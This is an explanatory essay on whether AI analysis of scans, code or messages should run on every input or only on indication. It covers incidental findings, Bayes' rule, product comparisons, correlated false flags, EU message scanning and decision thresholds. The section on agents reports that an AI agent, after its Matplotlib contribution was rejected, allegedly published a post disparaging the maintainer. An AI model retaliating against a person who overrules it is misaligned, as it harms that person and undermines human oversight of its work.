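# Running AI Analysis on Every Input or Only When There Is a Reason

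## What it means to run an AI analysis on everything

Software that analyses medical images, messages or program code can run on every input of a given type, or only when somebody has a reason to want the analysis. Hospitals, software projects and the companies that build AI systems all have to choose between the two. A CT scan for kidney stones illustrates the choice well.

A doctor who suspects a kidney stone may order a CT scan, a detailed cross-sectional X-ray. The scan also shows the liver, the spine and the aorta, the body's main artery. In *Noncontrast CT Scans for Kidney Stones Now Mined for More*, Patel, Ward and colleagues (2018) at the Cleveland Clinic used such scans to assess the fat around the organs and in the liver, the calcium in the aorta and the density of the vertebrae. These measurements are relevant to liver disease, heart disease and osteoporosis, the thinning of bone.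 The researchers argued that the extra analysis required no additional radiation, equipment or cost because the scan had already been done.

Software can now take many of these measurements without a human reader, and newer models go further. In October 2026, Penn Medicine's *AI model can uncover unseen health issues in CT scans* (2026) announced Percival, which University of Pennsylvania researchers trained on roughly 400,000 CT scans from about 50,000 patients. Percival can "run in the background" on scans doctors ordered for something else, while other models may need a user to name the condition of interest. In the developers' tests, it picked up traces of chronic kidney disease and of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and it flagged pancreatic cancer and cirrhosis much more reliably than a comparable model. Percival is still in preclinical testing, and early in 2027 the team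 hopes to start testing it with a view to clinical use.

Kwee, Yakar and colleagues (2023), radiologists in Groningen, propose the reverse for the same kidney-stone scan. In *Can we revolutionize diagnostic imaging by keeping Pandora's box closed?*, they suggest that an algorithm black out the liver, gallbladder, pancreas, spleen and bones before anyone reads the image. They argue that what radiologists happen to notice there generally leads to low-value care, and sometimes to harm. The hospital would archive the full scan in case a later question called for it.

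### The terms

An *indication* is a specific reason, such as a pain in the side or a reported fault, to expect that an analysis will help in a particular case. *Blanket analysis* runs on every input of a given kind, whether or not there is an indication.

*Screening* means looking for disease, or a raised risk of it, in people who seem healthy. The World Health Organization's cancer research agency, IARC (2025), contrasts it with early diagnosis, which is for people who already have symptoms. In general medicine, *opportunistic screening* means a preventive check during a visit for another reason. *Methodology for a fully automated pipeline of AI-based body composition tools* (Garrett, Pickhardt and Summers, 2025) explains that in radiology the term has come to mean the systematic use of images taken for another purpose. One example is measuring bone density on every kidney-stone scan.

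An *incidental finding* is something found during an examination made for another purpose. Doctors call a lesion found this way an incidentaloma. Incidental findings are common. Kwee and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the average frequency was 23.6%, and *First do no harm in responding to incidental imaging findings* (2024) gives a range of 20–40% for CT and MRI scans.

A *flag* is a positive result that software reports for someone to review, and it is a *false positive* if the condition is absent. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the software flags, and *specificity* is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Software from the firm Aidoc checks abdominal CT scans for 14 conditions in one pass, with an average sensitivity of 97% and an average specificity of 98% for the 11 newest, according to AuntMinnie's *Aidoc secures new FDA clearance for CT triage system*.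 For a typical condition among those 11, the software would flag about 97 of every 100 scans that show it and wrongly flag about two of every 100 that do not. The number of correct and false flags a hospital sees also depends on the *base rate*, the share of inputs that have the condition.

A correct flag can still do no good. *Overdiagnosis* is the correct detection of a condition that would never have harmed the person. Nobody can identify which patients were overdiagnosed because, as IARC observes, nobody can know what would have happened without the screening.

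A *cascade* is the chain of further tests, visits and treatments that one finding sets off. Kwee and colleagues describe a 72-year-old woman who had a chest CT for respiratory symptoms. Her chest was clear, but the scan showed an unclear spot in her liver. Doctors sampled the tissue twice and did one nuclear-medicine scan and five MRI scans. After three years the spot had not changed, and they concluded it was benign.

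### Four policies

Anyone who has a working analysis can do one of four things with it:

- run it on every input;
- run it on a selected group, such as patients in a certain age range;
- run it on request, when the person handling a case asks for it;
- run it on every input and show only some of the results.

Paras Lakhani, a radiologist at Thomas Jefferson University, described how on-demand and automatic AI analysis would work in a hospital, in a talk reported by the radiology news site AuntMinnie. In the on-demand version, the radiologist sends the AI server an image, or part of one such as a single liver lesion, and gets a result back. There are few false positives because few cases are sent. But sending each case is an extra step, and the software cannot catch anything on a scan that nobody sends. In the automatic version, every scan of a given type goes to the server, and the results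 can move urgent cases up the reading list.

When the analysis runs automatically, the hospital must also decide who sees the result first. A radiologist who checks it first can correct mistakes before they enter the patient's record, but this delays the result. If the result goes directly into the record, other doctors see it sooner but may act on a mistake. Lakhani thought that sending results directly would require software with high sensitivity and specificity, and a procedure for resolving disagreements between the radiologist and the software.

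Some hospitals already run AI on chest X-rays regardless of why they were taken. *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* (Cipriano, 2026) describes 41 hospitals in Poland, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Romania where software examined 494,688 chest X-rays between January 2025 and August 2026, including X-rays taken after injuries. Radiologists reviewed the images, an outside panel rechecked the flagged ones, and 4,288 examinations led to follow-up. Doctors found 209 previously unknown cancers, about one for every 2,400 X-rays and one for every 20 follow-ups. Because radiologists also read the images, 209 is an upper limit on how many detections the software added. Daniel Kvak, chief technology officer of the Prague company Carebot, presented the results.

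The same study suggests how many patients can be missed when the software is run only on a selected group. Among the 189 patients with a new cancer whose data allowed the comparison, 45.5% were outside the age range of the Czech lung screening programme because they were younger than 55 or older than 75. A hospital that ran the software only on people of screening age would have had fewer flags to deal with but lost the software's help with almost half of these patients.

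Showing only some results predates AI. Kwee and colleagues write that many radiologists at the Groningen hospital ignore all thyroid nodules that appear on CT scans done for other reasons, and leave them out of the report, because low-risk thyroid cancer is well known to be overdiagnosed. Software could apply such a rule to every scan. Blacking out the organs is stricter, because then even the radiologist does not see the nodule.

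### Cheap to run, costly to answer

The limits on human time used to decide much of what was analyzed. An extra measurement took minutes of a specialist's time, so it was made only when somebody wanted it. Blood tests are still done on request. A laboratory could measure a great many values in one tube of blood, but Kwee and colleagues point out that no doctor requests them all, knowing that some would come back abnormal by chance, and each value carries its own charge. A scan captures everything within the frame without a separate request or charge for each part, and radiologists customarily look at all of it.

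Software removes most of the remaining cost. Garrett and colleagues timed their measuring software on 1,242 abdominal CT scans from kidney donors, and it took about 150 seconds per scan on a single graphics processor. They expect poorer hospitals to have trouble affording the hardware, but once a hospital owns it, analyzing another scan costs almost nothing. *Opportunistic Screening Techniques for Analysis of CT Scans* lists "virtually for free" among the promises people have made about the idea, and for the computing alone that is nearly accurate.

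Dealing with the results takes as much work as it did before. Somebody must look at each flag, decide whether it matters, tell the patient and arrange what comes next. Sutter Health's *AI Support at Scale Sets One Health System Apart* (2026) projected that its AI platform would analyse 740,000 images during 2026 and flag 17,000 cases, or about 47 a day. At Duke University, three trained staff passed on unexpected findings that were not emergencies, and a study of the programme covered 3,542 examinations over twelve months. According to RSNA's *Knowing When to Respond to Incidental Findings*, these examinations led to more than 2,000 follow-up scans, over 100 other procedures and over 100 referrals. The work was useful, since about 11% of the findings led to a diagnosis of cancer.

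Radiologists at Emory University, writing for the American College of Radiology in ACR (2023), worried that running several algorithms on one scan would add to alert fatigue, in which people who get too many false alarms stop attending to any of them. They agreed that a physician should review every incidental finding when AI runs on one current patient at a time. But most of the group thought that reviewing and communicating every finding might not be feasible when researchers run AI over thousands of old scans, even though some of those patients may have a lung nodule that nobody followed up.

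Outside medicine, the imbalance is plainest in open-source software, programs whose code anyone may read and reuse. These projects invite strangers to report security flaws, and volunteers handle most of the reports. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes what happened once people could have an AI program scan a project and submit reports automatically. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated that a popular project used to receive two or three reports a week. Some now receive hundreds at once, and he said each takes two to eight hours of a maintainer's time. At that rate, a hundred reports take between 200 and 800 hours. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used tool curl, estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports he received in 2025 were legitimate.

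Most of the wasted hours had gone on reports that were wrong. By May 2026, improvements in AI had made the reports to curl much better, but the pressure on its maintainers was worse. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg as writing that the quality was higher than ever, that reports were arriving at double the speed of 2025, more than one a day, and that he was working more than he ever had. Those hours now went on flaws worth fixing, which is a real gain for curl's users, but the number of people available to fix them was still limited.

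### Agents that choose their own next step

The programs that send in these reports are *AI agents*, systems that work towards a goal by choosing their own next step, such as reading a file, running a test or sending a message, and then choosing again based on the result. Unlike a hospital, which can set its policy on scans once in a committee, an agent faces the same choice at every step. If a programmer asks an agent to repair one function, it could also search the rest of the program for faults, rewrite a passage that already works, or open a report with another project. Each of these takes the agent very little effort, but a person has to deal with the results.

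An agent can also change things, whereas scan software only flags them, so a mistake may take effect before anyone has looked. Even an agent that only proposes a change can cause trouble. In early 2026 an agent submitted a contribution to Matplotlib, a tool for drawing charts, whose maintainers did not accept submissions from agents. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, rejected it. According to Axios, the agent then allegedly published a blog post disparaging him, and a day later it posted an apology promising to read projects' policies before contributing. Reading the policy first would have shown the agent that it should not submit. Researchers have begun to use benchmarks to test whether agents make such checks unprompted.

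### The case for each side

The argument for analysing everything starts with diseases that give doctors no reason to look for them. Osteoporosis affects about 26% of American women aged 65 and over, according to *Artificial intelligence for opportunistic screening of osteoporosis across multiple imaging modalities*. It often stays undetected until a bone breaks, so a doctor who waits for symptoms will often be too late to prevent the fracture.

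Testing only when there is an indication also depends on whom doctors refer. According to NYU Langone, doctors referred Black and Hispanic women for bone density tests less readily because their training had for years presented these patients as having a lower risk of bone loss than White patients. Software that measures bone on every CT scan doesn't require a referral for a bone density test, though it can only help people who have had a CT scan. Program code can also contain faults that nobody had reason to suspect. The security company Aisle used its agent to find three flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

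But findings can also harm people who felt well. Matthew Davenport, a radiologist at Michigan Medicine, told RSNA that some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have hurt the patient, and that fast, lethal ones rarely turn up by chance before symptoms appear. Early detection mostly helps with the cancers in between. In *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey*, 77.2% of physicians had seen a cascade of care lead to an invasive test for one of their patients, and about half had seen one lead to a hospital stay. These figures are shares of physicians, so they show that cascades are familiar to doctors but not how often a given finding starts one.

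Kwee and colleagues also make an ethical argument, which they take from the epidemiologists Cochrane and Holland. A doctor whose patient asks for help does what is possible and is not to blame for the gaps in medical knowledge, but a doctor who screens people unasked should have conclusive evidence that screening changes the course of the disease for a significant proportion of them. A hospital that runs an analysis nobody requested therefore needs the same kind of evidence. But patients disagree with this position, and Kwee and colleagues concede that the vast majority want to hear about everything on their scans. Despite his doubts about treatment, Davenport thinks that withholding a finding without asking the patient takes away a decision that belongs to the patient.

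Part of the dispute comes from treating all findings alike. Perry Pickhardt, a co-author of the measuring software, insisted to RSNA that opportunistic screening and incidentalomas are quite different. Every patient has a bone density, and a low one points to a known disease with known treatments. An unclear spot on the liver may lead only to more scans. On this view, a hospital could measure bone density on every kidney-stone scan and still be slow to pursue a liver spot. That seems right, but the argument doesn't extend to Percival's flags for pancreatic cancer or the flags on those half a million chest X-rays. Those flags point to suspected disease that some patients have and most do not, much as an incidentaloma does. For incidental findings, Davenport wants trials that include ignoring them as an option.

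## Estimating how often a flag will be right

To choose among the four policies, a hospital needs to know what share of flagged people will have the condition, which is called the *positive predictive value*. Software makers usually publish sensitivity, the share of people with the condition who are flagged, and specificity, the share of people without it who are not flagged. Neither number gives the positive predictive value by itself, because that also depends heavily on the base rate.

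### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, connects the numbers:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of all scans that the software flags correctly. The denominator adds the share it flags wrongly, so the result is the fraction of flags that are correct.

Suppose software with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% reads scans from 10,000 patients, 1% of whom have the condition. It flags 90 of the 100 patients who have it and 495 of the 9,900 who don't, so 15% of the 585 flags are right. If 5% of the patients had the condition instead, 450 flags would be right and 475 would be wrong, so 49% would be right.

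| Base rate | Patients with the condition | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 5% | 500 | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |

The software is identical in every row, but how far a doctor can trust its flags depends on the group's base rate. A flag is probably right at a base rate of 20% and almost certainly wrong at 0.1%.

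Readers can do this calculation in their heads by using odds. The software flags 90% of people with the condition and 5% of people without it, so a flag multiplies the odds of the condition by 18. Odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99, which is again a probability of about 15%. This software's flags are right more often than wrong only if more than one patient in 19 has the condition.

An indication raises the base rate. Patients whose doctors suspect a disease have it more often than patients who came in with a broken wrist, so a flag for that disease is more likely to be right in the first group. This is much of the statistical case for running an analysis only on request.

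When a condition is rare, improving specificity raises the share of flags that are right much more than improving sensitivity does. At a base rate of 1%, raising the example software's sensitivity from 90% to 100% adds ten correct flags per 10,000 cases, and 17% of flags are then right. Raising its specificity from 95% to 99% instead cuts the false flags from 495 to 99, and 48% of flags are then right.

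### Seven products on the same X-rays

Commercial products vary widely in how often their flags are right. Ahmed Maiter and colleagues at Sheffield Teaching Hospitals ran seven commercial AI products on chest X-rays from 5,235 adults referred by primary care for any reason. *Commercial AI Varies in Lung Cancer Detection* reports that 1.4% of these patients had a confirmed lung cancer that was visible on the X-ray. According to AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection*, the products caught between 20.8% and 77.8% of those cancers, and their specificity ranged from 58.9% to 98.4%. Their positive predictive value, the share of flags that were right, ranged from 1.5% to 28.4%.

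Even with the best product on this measure, more than seven flags in ten were wrong. With the worst, a flagged patient was hardly more likely to have a visible cancer than any other patient in the sample. The radiologists who originally reported the X-rays caught 59.7% of the visible cancers with a specificity of 98.6%, so by Bayes' rule about 37% of their positive reports were right. Three products found more tumours than the radiologists and four found fewer, but all seven raised more false alarms, from 10 to 2,039 extra. In the researchers' worst case, every extra false alarm would lead to a CT scan, and the added cost would range from £1,200 to £244,000.

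Overall accuracy, the share of all X-rays that a product classifies correctly, is close to useless here. The products scored between 58.7% and 97.5%, and the radiologists scored 98.1%. A program that never flagged anything would have scored 98.6%, because 98.6% of the patients had no visible cancer.

The comparison covers only one hospital trust and one X-ray system. It included 72 visible cancers, according to *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals 'Significant Variability' with AI CXR Software* (Hall, 2026), so a single cancer changes a product's sensitivity by more than a percentage point. But that imprecision is far too small to explain sensitivities ranging from 21% to 78%.

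The base rate can be much lower than Sheffield's when software runs on every chest X-ray a hospital takes. In the 41-hospital study that Cipriano reported, only about one X-ray in 2,400 led to a new cancer diagnosis. About one in 20 follow-ups found cancer, but people had already rejected some of the software's flags, so that figure is not its positive predictive value. Software with a specificity of 95% would have falsely flagged roughly 24,700 of the study's half a million X-rays. The hospitals followed up only 4,288 examinations, so either the software was much more specific than that or reviewers rejected most of its flags.

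### Why published accuracy can mislead

Developers often test software on collections of images in which disease is common, because a random sample may contain too few cases to measure sensitivity. For example, 386 X-rays picked at random from a population like Sheffield's would contain about five visible cancers. In an earlier test of seven products, covered in Diagnostic Imaging's *Four out of Seven AI Algorithms Offer Better Lung Nodule Detection*, 144 of 386 patients had lung nodules, a base rate of 37%. On that set, 91% of the flags from the software in the worked example would be right, compared with 20% at Sheffield's base rate.

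Four of the seven products in that test were better than the radiologists were on average at telling X-rays with nodules from those without. Two of the four, Annalise Enterprise CXR and ChestEye, were also among the Sheffield seven, all of which raised more false alarms than the radiologists' reports. Ju Gang Nam, a radiologist at Seoul National University Hospital, complained in AuntMinnie's *AI improves lung nodule detection in health screening* that researchers had often used arbitrarily selected, disease-rich sets of old images. Nam's team instead ran a randomised trial in a realistic population, people having health check-ups, and the software still improved nodule detection.

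Putting a hospital's own base rate into Bayes' rule corrects for disease-rich test sets, but not for changes in sensitivity and specificity between patients. Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Commercially available chest radiograph AI tools for detecting airspace disease*, tested four products on X-rays from 2,040 consecutive adults at four Danish hospitals. The X-rays date from January 2020 and the products are old by now, so the results are mainly useful for showing how performance varied between patients. One target was airspace disease, the cloudy pattern that pneumonia or fluid in the lungs can cause. The products' specificity for it was 85–96% on X-rays that were normal or had a single finding, but 27–69% on X-rays with four or more findings. Their sensitivity was also poor for faint airspace disease, at 33–61%.

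About a quarter of the Danish patients without airspace disease had four or more other findings. A developer who tests mostly on clear-cut images will therefore publish a higher specificity than the product will achieve on an ordinary ward full of elderly patients. RSNA's *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-ray* (2023) reports that only 40–50% of the products' flags for airspace disease were right. For pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, the figure was 56–86%, against 96% for radiologists. Airspace disease was about five times as common as pneumothorax in these patients, but its flags were less reliable because the products' specificity for it was much worse. A hospital therefore can't rank its analyses by base rate alone.

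Measured sensitivity also depends on what counts as a miss. In *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, radiologists used CT scans to confirm 3,573 abnormalities, of which 55.4% were visible on the matching X-ray, and the study calculated sensitivity on the visible ones. This is fair to the software, which cannot be expected to find what the X-ray doesn't show, but the abnormalities left out still matter to the patient. A product that catches 90% of visible abnormalities and none of the others would catch only about half of the total.

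Specificity can also hide how much there is to check, because it counts a scan with six false marks the same as a scan with one. *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists* counted individual marks on chest CT scans from 102 patients. Two commercial systems made 5.3 to 8.0 false marks per scan, compared with 1.6 to 3.6 for two radiologists, who also found more of the real nodules.

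Radiologists normally know why the patient came in and can look at previous scans, which helps them a great deal in avoiding false alarms. In one Danish case, every product mistook a long-standing rounding at the lower corner of a 72-year-old man's lung for fluid. An earlier X-ray would show that such a mark had been there for years. Louis Plesner, who led the Danish study, told RSNA that many earlier studies claiming AI was better than radiologists had shown the radiologists only the image. Withholding the history lowers the radiologists' scores and makes the software look better in comparison than it would in a clinic.

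### When a radiologist uses the software

All these figures describe software working alone. In most hospitals, a radiologist would look at the flag, and a good one might discard the false ones. Lemke and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich tested this in a 2026 study published in *Academic Radiology*. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* describes the design. Five radiologists with between one and six years' experience read X-rays from 1,200 consecutive patients. Each read every case five times, once unaided and once with each of four commercial AI systems, with at least two weeks between sessions and the cases in random order. They looked for five kinds of abnormality, including lung nodules and fluid around the lungs.

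None of the four systems consistently improved accuracy. For nodules and for fluid, several of the 20 pairings of a radiologist with a system were less accurate than the radiologist alone, because false positives went up. Three of the five radiologists read faster with AI, by a median of 6 to 17 seconds per case, and four reported more confidence in their diagnoses. AI had little effect on further imaging, though the radiologist in one pairing recommended fewer CT scans. In some pairings, the radiologist also asked for a senior colleague's opinion less often.

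Greater confidence without greater accuracy is a problem, and the researchers worried about *automation bias*, the tendency to accept what a machine reports. Maiter and colleagues, quoted by Hall, expect the same even from experienced radiologists, who may hesitate to overrule the software because they would be accountable if it was right. The Munich readers were fairly junior, so the result may not apply to specialists. The researchers also judged the readings against the final clinical reports, adding CT results where they had them. If a report had missed a faint nodule and there was no CT scan, a system that found the nodule would have been marked wrong. Even so, the study gives a hospital little reason to assume that a human check will remove the false flags.

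### Many analyses at once

A hospital that runs one analysis on every scan will be tempted to add more, and each one it adds makes a false flag more likely. Suppose it runs twenty, each of which wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, and the errors are independent, meaning that a false flag from one analysis doesn't change the chance of a false flag from another. About 36% of healthy people (0.95²⁰) would then get no flags, and the other 64% would get at least one.

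The same calculation applies to products already on sale. Aidoc's 11 newest analyses have an average specificity of 98%. If their mistakes were independent, about 20% of patients with none of the conditions they look for would get at least one flag. To limit false flags to 5% of healthy people across twenty analyses, each analysis would need a specificity of about 99.7%. Developers can usually reach that level by setting the software to require stronger evidence before it flags anything, but it will then miss more true cases.

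In practice, mistakes are not independent. Several images in the Danish study caused errors in every product that could read them. For example, all four products flagged a fold of skin on a 78-year-old man's X-ray as a collapsed lung. Mistakes on different conditions can cluster too, since a blurred scan or an unusual body may trigger false flags from several analyses at once. In the extreme case, all twenty analyses are wrong about the same people, so only 5% of healthy people get a false flag, but each of them gets twenty.

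Twenty analyses that are each wrong on 5% of healthy people produce an average of one false flag per healthy person, whether or not their errors are correlated. Correlation changes who receives the flags, so that most patients get none and a few, often those with the most complicated scans, get many. This may make the work somewhat easier for the staff who answer the flags, because one look at a blurred scan can dismiss several at once.

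Correlated mistakes also limit the benefit of a popular remedy, which is to act only when two products agree. If two products like the one in the worked example made independent mistakes, then at a base rate of 1% both would flag 81 of the 100 true cases but only about 25 of the 9,900 others, so roughly three in four joint flags would be right. The second product adds much less if the same skin folds and scars mislead both. AuntMinnie reports that the Sheffield products had an agreement score of only 0.24, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement comes from differences in how readily the products flag anything, so the low score doesn't show that their mistakes were independent.

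Running one analysis repeatedly has a similar effect. If a person has a scan every year and each scan has an independent 5% chance of a false flag, 40% of healthy people will have at least one within ten years. This applies to false flags caused by something specific to one scan, such as a skin fold or a bad angle. A false flag caused by a lasting feature of the body, such as an old scar, tends to return in the same person every year. Fewer people are affected, but somebody must recognise the scar each time or the follow-up starts again.

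Repeating the analysis also lowers the base rate. In the worked example, the first round finds 90 of 100 cases and leaves 10. Suppose 20 new cases develop before the second round a year later, making 30 cases among about 9,900 people. If the software is as likely to catch a case it missed before as a new one, it flags 27 of the 30, along with 494 people who don't have the condition. Only 5% of flags are right, down from 15%, so a hospital that judges a yearly programme by its first round will overestimate how often flags in the second are right.

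### Scanning private messages

The base rate is even lower when companies scan private messages for child sexual abuse material. In the European Union, an interim regulation adopted in July 2026 allows providers to do this voluntarily until April 2028 for messages without end-to-end encryption (which lets only the sender and receiver read them). *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, describes the negotiations over a permanent law, whose next round is due on 8 December 2026.

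Nobody knows the true base rate, but suppose that one message in a million contains abuse material and a service carries a billion messages. A detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, far better than any of the chest X-ray products achieved on cancer, would flag 900 of the 1,000 illegal messages and about a million innocent ones, so fewer than one flag in a thousand would be right. For about half the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one innocent message in a million.

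Whether a detector can be that good depends on what it looks for. Software can compare an image with a database of confirmed abuse images, and an innocent photograph will rarely match one. To find new abuse images or grooming (an adult approaching a child online with a view to abuse), software must judge material it has never seen, and it will make many more mistakes. The governments disagree about which of these searches to allow. The article's Chinese version, *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026), summarises a leaked German diplomatic cable of 18 November, according to which at least nine member states wanted providers to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming. Some others would leave out grooming, and some would allow only searches for known images.

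The European Parliament insists that providers monitor users only in a targeted way and with a judge's permission, which is closer to running analysis only when there is a reason (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). By Bayes' rule, targeting can make each flag much more likely to be right. If suspicion narrowed the search to accounts where one message in a hundred was illegal, about 90% of the flags from the same 99.9% detector would be right. Some also oppose scanning everyone on principle. Breyer (2026), a campaigner against the law, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 cybersecurity and privacy scientists signed an open letter urging the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning.

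The case for scanning widely is that a targeted search starts only when somebody suspects something, and a child who is being groomed may tell nobody. The Internet Watch Foundation, a child-protection group, says that matching known images works, is already in use and protects privacy. In the cable, Spain's representative pointed to more than 1,000 abuse videos that Spanish civil-society groups had found on TikTok, and the Commission's representative said legal uncertainty was keeping some providers from searching throughout the EU. Eurochild, a children's rights network, cited a coalition that wants a permanent legal basis that also covers grooming.

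A supporter of scanning can accept the arithmetic and still think that one rescued child justifies many mistaken flags, which is a question about when a flag should lead to action. But it matters how many mistaken flags there are for each child rescued, and to work that out legislators would need the share of reports that police find irrelevant, separately for known images, new images and grooming. A representative of the German civil-rights group Digitale Gesellschaft complained that the Commission's own evaluation of voluntary scanning did not clearly establish whether scanning at this scale was proportionate.

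## Working out whether a result should change what is done

A flag that is right 15% of the time easily justifies looking up the patient's previous X-ray, but not removing part of a lung. In the 1970s the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer developed a formula for this kind of judgement, based only on the good done by acting when the patient has the condition and the harm done by acting when the patient doesn't.

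### The action threshold

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, derive the formula from the four ways a decision about treatment can turn out. A person with the disease does better with treatment than without it, and the difference is the benefit, B. A person without the disease does worse with treatment than without it, and that difference is the harm, H. If the probability of disease is p, treating gains p × B on average and loses (1 − p) × H. The gain and the loss are equal when

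p = H ÷ (H + B)

This probability is the *action threshold*. Above it, acting does more good than harm on average, and below it more harm than good.

Suppose a disease seriously injures 20% of the people who have it, a drug prevents half of those injuries, and the drug seriously injures 2% of everyone who takes it. For a person with the disease, the drug lowers the risk of serious injury by 10 percentage points and adds 2, so B is 8 points. For a person without the disease, it only adds the 2 points. The threshold is 2 ÷ (2 + 8), or 20%.

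That calculation gives injuries from the drug and from the disease equal weight, but many patients would not. Djulbegovic and colleagues therefore multiply the harm of treatment by a factor for how much the patient minds it. The threshold is 40% for someone who minds the drug's injuries twice as much as the disease's, and 60% for someone who minds them three times as much. If a flag is right 49% of the time, the first patient should take the drug after being flagged and the second should decline it.

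The formula assumes that a person either has the disease or doesn't, which suits cancer better than many of the things software measures on a scan. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that past a certain age everyone has some disease of the heart's arteries, so it makes little sense to ask how probable it is. They take the disease as given and compare the patient's risk of a bad event, such as a heart attack, with a different threshold, which is the harm of treatment divided by the share of events it prevents. For the same drug, the threshold is 2% ÷ 0.5 = 4%, so a patient whose risk is higher than that should take it. A measurement of bone density or of calcium in the arteries is useful in this way if it can move a patient's estimated risk across such a threshold.

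### When a result can make a difference

If every possible result leaves the probability on the same side of the threshold, the analysis cannot change the decision. The 10,000 scans show this if the threshold is 20%. At a base rate of 1%, a flag raises the probability to only 15%, so the doctor should not act, just as she would not have acted without the software. At a base rate of 5%, a flag raises the probability to 49%, and she should act.

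The software starts to be useful at a base rate of about 1.4%, where a flag raises the probability of the condition to 20%. If the base rate is above 20%, the doctor should act on everybody unless something tells her otherwise, so only an unflagged scan could change her decision. Above a base rate of about 70%, even an unflagged patient has a better than 20% chance of having the condition, and the software is useless again. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer called the lower limit the testing threshold and the upper limit the test-treatment threshold. Their version also counts the risks of the test itself, which narrow the useful range. MSD Manual's *Clinical Decision-Making Strategies* still teaches doctors the same rule.

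Whether a result should change what is done depends on the action being considered. It takes a higher probability of disease to justify a biopsy than a blood test, so a flag indicating a 15% probability can justify the blood test but not the biopsy. To know whether an analysis is worth running, a hospital has to say what it would do about a flag, and many evaluations of medical AI don't address this.

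### Net benefit

The threshold settles one patient's case. To compare whole policies, such as acting on every flag or on none, Vickers and Elkin introduced a single score in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). If t is the threshold,

net benefit = (true positives ÷ people) − (false positives ÷ people) × t ÷ (1 − t)

The last factor is the odds at the threshold, which *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* describes as an exchange rate between harm and benefit. At a threshold of 20% the odds are 1 to 4, so the harm of four false positives cancels out the benefit of one true positive. A doctor who has never thought about thresholds can supply the rate by saying how many people she would biopsy to find one cancer. If her answer is five, her threshold is 20%.

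Acting on nobody always scores 0. At a base rate of 1%, with 90 correct flags and 495 wrong ones per 10,000 people, acting on every flag scores 0.009 − 0.0495 × 0.25, or about −0.003. At 5%, with 450 correct flags and 475 wrong ones, acting on every flag scores about +0.033, equivalent to treating 331 true cases per 10,000 people and nobody else.

| Base rate | Act on nobody | Act on every flag | Act on everybody |
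|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | −0.003 | −0.238 |
| 5% | 0 | +0.033 | −0.188 |
| 20% | 0 | +0.170 | 0 |
| 80% | 0 | +0.718 | +0.750 |

The best policy moves from left to right as the condition becomes more common. Acting on the people flagged is better than acting on nobody exactly when the share of flags that are correct is above the threshold.

In *Advancing diagnostic equity through artificial intelligence chest radiograph screening for osteoporosis* (2026), Chen, Chang and colleagues made this comparison for software that screens chest X-rays for weak bones. They used records of 2,384 adults in Taiwan, 44 years old on average, who had paid for a health check that included a chest X-ray and had also had a bone density scan. The density scan was abnormal in 118 of them, a base rate of 5%. The software flagged 255 people, 94 of them correctly. Some of the researchers work for Acer Medical,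 which helped develop the software.

For participants aged 50 and over, the study compares referring flagged people for a bone density scan with referring everybody and referring nobody. Referring flagged people had the highest net benefit at every threshold from 5% to 30%, the range the researchers had chosen in advance. For participants of all ages, at a threshold of 20%, the net benefit formula gives about +0.023 for referring flagged people and −0.188 for referring everybody. Referring everybody would find the 24 cases the software missed, but it would also send 2,105 more people without the condition for a scan. Referring everybody is the better choice only for someone who would accept about 88 needless scans to find one more case.

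The result is worse for younger women. Among the 961 women under 50, the software flagged about 60, and five of them had low bone density for their age. At a threshold of 20%, acting on those flags scores −0.009, which is worse than ignoring them. At 5%, which may be more reasonable for a quick scan with little radiation, it scores +0.002. But Chen and colleagues also warn that low density before 50 doesn't amount to osteoporosis and may not call for the same care. This reduces the benefit of finding it and raises the threshold. On these numbers, a hospital would have good reason to run the software on women over 50 but not on younger women.

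People can have a negative net benefit too. *Challenges for Opticians in Evaluating Small Pigmented Choroidal Lesions* compares opticians and optometrists with an AI system at deciding which dark spots at the back of the eye might be melanoma. At a threshold of 30%, the opticians scored −0.1 and the AI system +0.1. If 30% were the right threshold, patients would have been better off if the opticians had referred nobody. But 30% seems much too high, because melanoma of the eye can kill and a referral is only an appointment. At 10%, the opticians scored +0.1 and the AI system +0.2. Whether the opticians were doing harm therefore depends on the right threshold, which can't be determined by measuring their accuracy.

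"Refer all" doesn't always mean the same thing either. In *AI-augmented ECG for pre-echocardiography triage*, software used a recording of the heart's electrical activity to decide who needed an ultrasound of the heart (an echo). A physician at a heart centre had already examined every patient and requested the ultrasound, and 17–20% turned out to have disease. "Echo for all" was therefore current medical practice, and much harder to beat than a policy of scanning the general population would have been.

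Models that make quick predictions from poor data tend to be useful only at low thresholds. For a model in *Non-invasive opportunistic screening for diabetes mellitus*, net benefit was about zero or negative at thresholds above 45%. A flag from such a model may be enough reason to order a blood test, but not to prescribe a drug.

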